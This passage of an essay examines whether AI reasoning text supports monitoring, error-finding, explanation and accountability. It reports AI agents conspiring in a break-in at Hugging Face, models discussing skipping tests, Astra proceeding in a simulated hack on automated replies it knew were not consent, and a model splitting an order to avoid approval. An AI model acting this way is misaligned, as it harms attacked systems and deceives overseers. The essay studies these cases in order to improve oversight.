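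Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, objects that the investigators mostly had the system's own description of itself and never examined its activations. This criticism is fair, especially because METR could not run the main model again. But the investigators could check the agents' accounts against their actions, which the transcripts also recorded. METR could trace nearly all of a sample of messages back to the actions that had sent them.

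Henry also quotes OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring of reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed cheating, but OpenAI made it already knowing the details of the attack. It is also mostly about an older research model, and Astra writes less.

### What people understand

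So far, most readers of the reasoning have been other models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical practice to use one leading AI agent to monitor another. But the original hope was that people could follow the reasoning too.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps of a chain of thought influenced later ones. They determined the correct answers counterfactually, by comparing what a model writes with and without a change to an earlier step. Participants chose the right step 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

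Pooling the participants' answers helped only a little. On questions where participants largely agreed, the most popular answer was right 42% of the time. People who guess at random rarely agree, so the participants apparently shared an idea of how the argument fitted together, and that idea was usually wrong. Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, they seem to have answered according to what would plausibly matter.

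Levy and colleagues conclude that readers should investigate reasoning text rather than take it at face value. But their result depends on how they measured influence. If a model can work out a total in two ways, changing a figure it used may not change the total, and a reader who picked that figure would be counted as wrong. Even so, participants scored so close to chance that readers should not trust their own sense of which step was decisive.

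This is compatible with the success of automated monitors, because the tasks are different. Baker and colleagues' monitor only had to find evidence of cheating, and a single sentence about skipping the tests would be enough. Levy and colleagues' participants had to work out how one part of the text affected another. If the tasks were swapped, people might do well and a monitor might do badly.

The experiment tested understanding, so it does not show whether reading the reasoning makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. It could, because a reader who thinks they have followed an argument has less reason to check it, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge.

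### Errors, misconduct and explanations

Whether the reasoning is informative enough depends on how someone wants to use it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring can detect, but a person affected by a decision usually wants to know why it went the way it did.

Finding errors is the least demanding use of the text, which only has to be legible and contain the figures that the model went on to use. If a model comparing builders adds $300 of travel costs to a quote of $4,500 and writes $4,300, anyone can see that the total should be $4,800, whatever else the model left out. Readers have more trouble telling whether a mistake mattered, because people are poor at judging which steps influenced later ones. They can find out by correcting the figure and running the model again from that point. Readers learn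 less from finding no errors, because the model may have made a mistake in its activations without writing it down, or misread the quote to begin with.

Catching misconduct is more demanding, because it depends on the model writing down something incriminating that it could have left out. But the text doesn't have to be complete, since one sentence about splitting an order to avoid approval is enough to justify an investigation. Some false alarms are also acceptable if someone has time to check them, and a monitor can fill some of the gaps in the text by looking at the model's actions.

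The reasoning text can also help to distinguish a deliberate breach from an honest mistake. OpenAI describes a simulated hacking test by AISI in which Astra often asked the user for permission before going further. It sometimes continued after receiving only automated replies, and in some of those cases its reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated. Without that text, an investigator might have assumed that Astra took the replies for consent. However, Astra also often considered whether the whole situation was simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour.

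Explaining a decision to the person it affects is the most demanding use of the reasoning. An applicant turned down by a bank needs to know what decided their case. If it was their postcode, reasoning that mentions only income and debts is inadequate, even if everything it says is accurate. The applicant may spend a year paying off debts and be turned down again. A monitor can make up for an omission by looking at the model's actions, but an applicant generally has only the reasoning.

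The applicant is also likely to see only a summary of the reasoning. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) treats this as a decision about whether outside auditors and the people who depend on AI systems should be able to understand those systems. Developers' reasons for withholding the raw text do not make a summary a better explanation.

Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. This made the models easier to monitor when the monitor could read the new reasoning, but helped less when the monitor saw only the new answer. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users, though it calls the results preliminary.

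Astra is a partial exception. On the health questions that included a patient's opinion, its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, even though its reasoning was less revealing. Developers can train answers without putting direct pressure on the reasoning, so explanations for users might improve while the reasoning becomes less revealing. For now, a bank that wants to tell an applicant what decided their case can do so more reliably by changing the details one at a time and rerunning the model than by quoting its reasoning. However, this method only tests the details that someone thinks to change.

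### Holding someone responsible

Reasoning text also matters to people who later have to judge a decision they weren't involved in. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not come at the expense of "scrutability". They call the attack on Hugging Face a conspiracy and say that AI "turned guilty" in the summer of 2026.

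Words like "conspiracy" and "guilty" usually imply intentions as well as acts. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence for anything like an intention came largely from what the agents wrote in their reasoning and to one another. If they had written only commands, investigators could still have established what happened to Hugging Face's servers, but they would have had much more trouble showing that the agents recognised the attack was not allowed. Whether the agents recognised this also matters for judging the developer, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions requires different precautions from one that knowingly ignores them.

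Accountability also requires that someone outside the company can see the text. METR saw the transcripts because OpenAI agreed to share them, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, but the public can't check that.

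American state laws do not guarantee even this much access. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that they require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could report an attack on time and still delete the model's reasoning that would help explain it.
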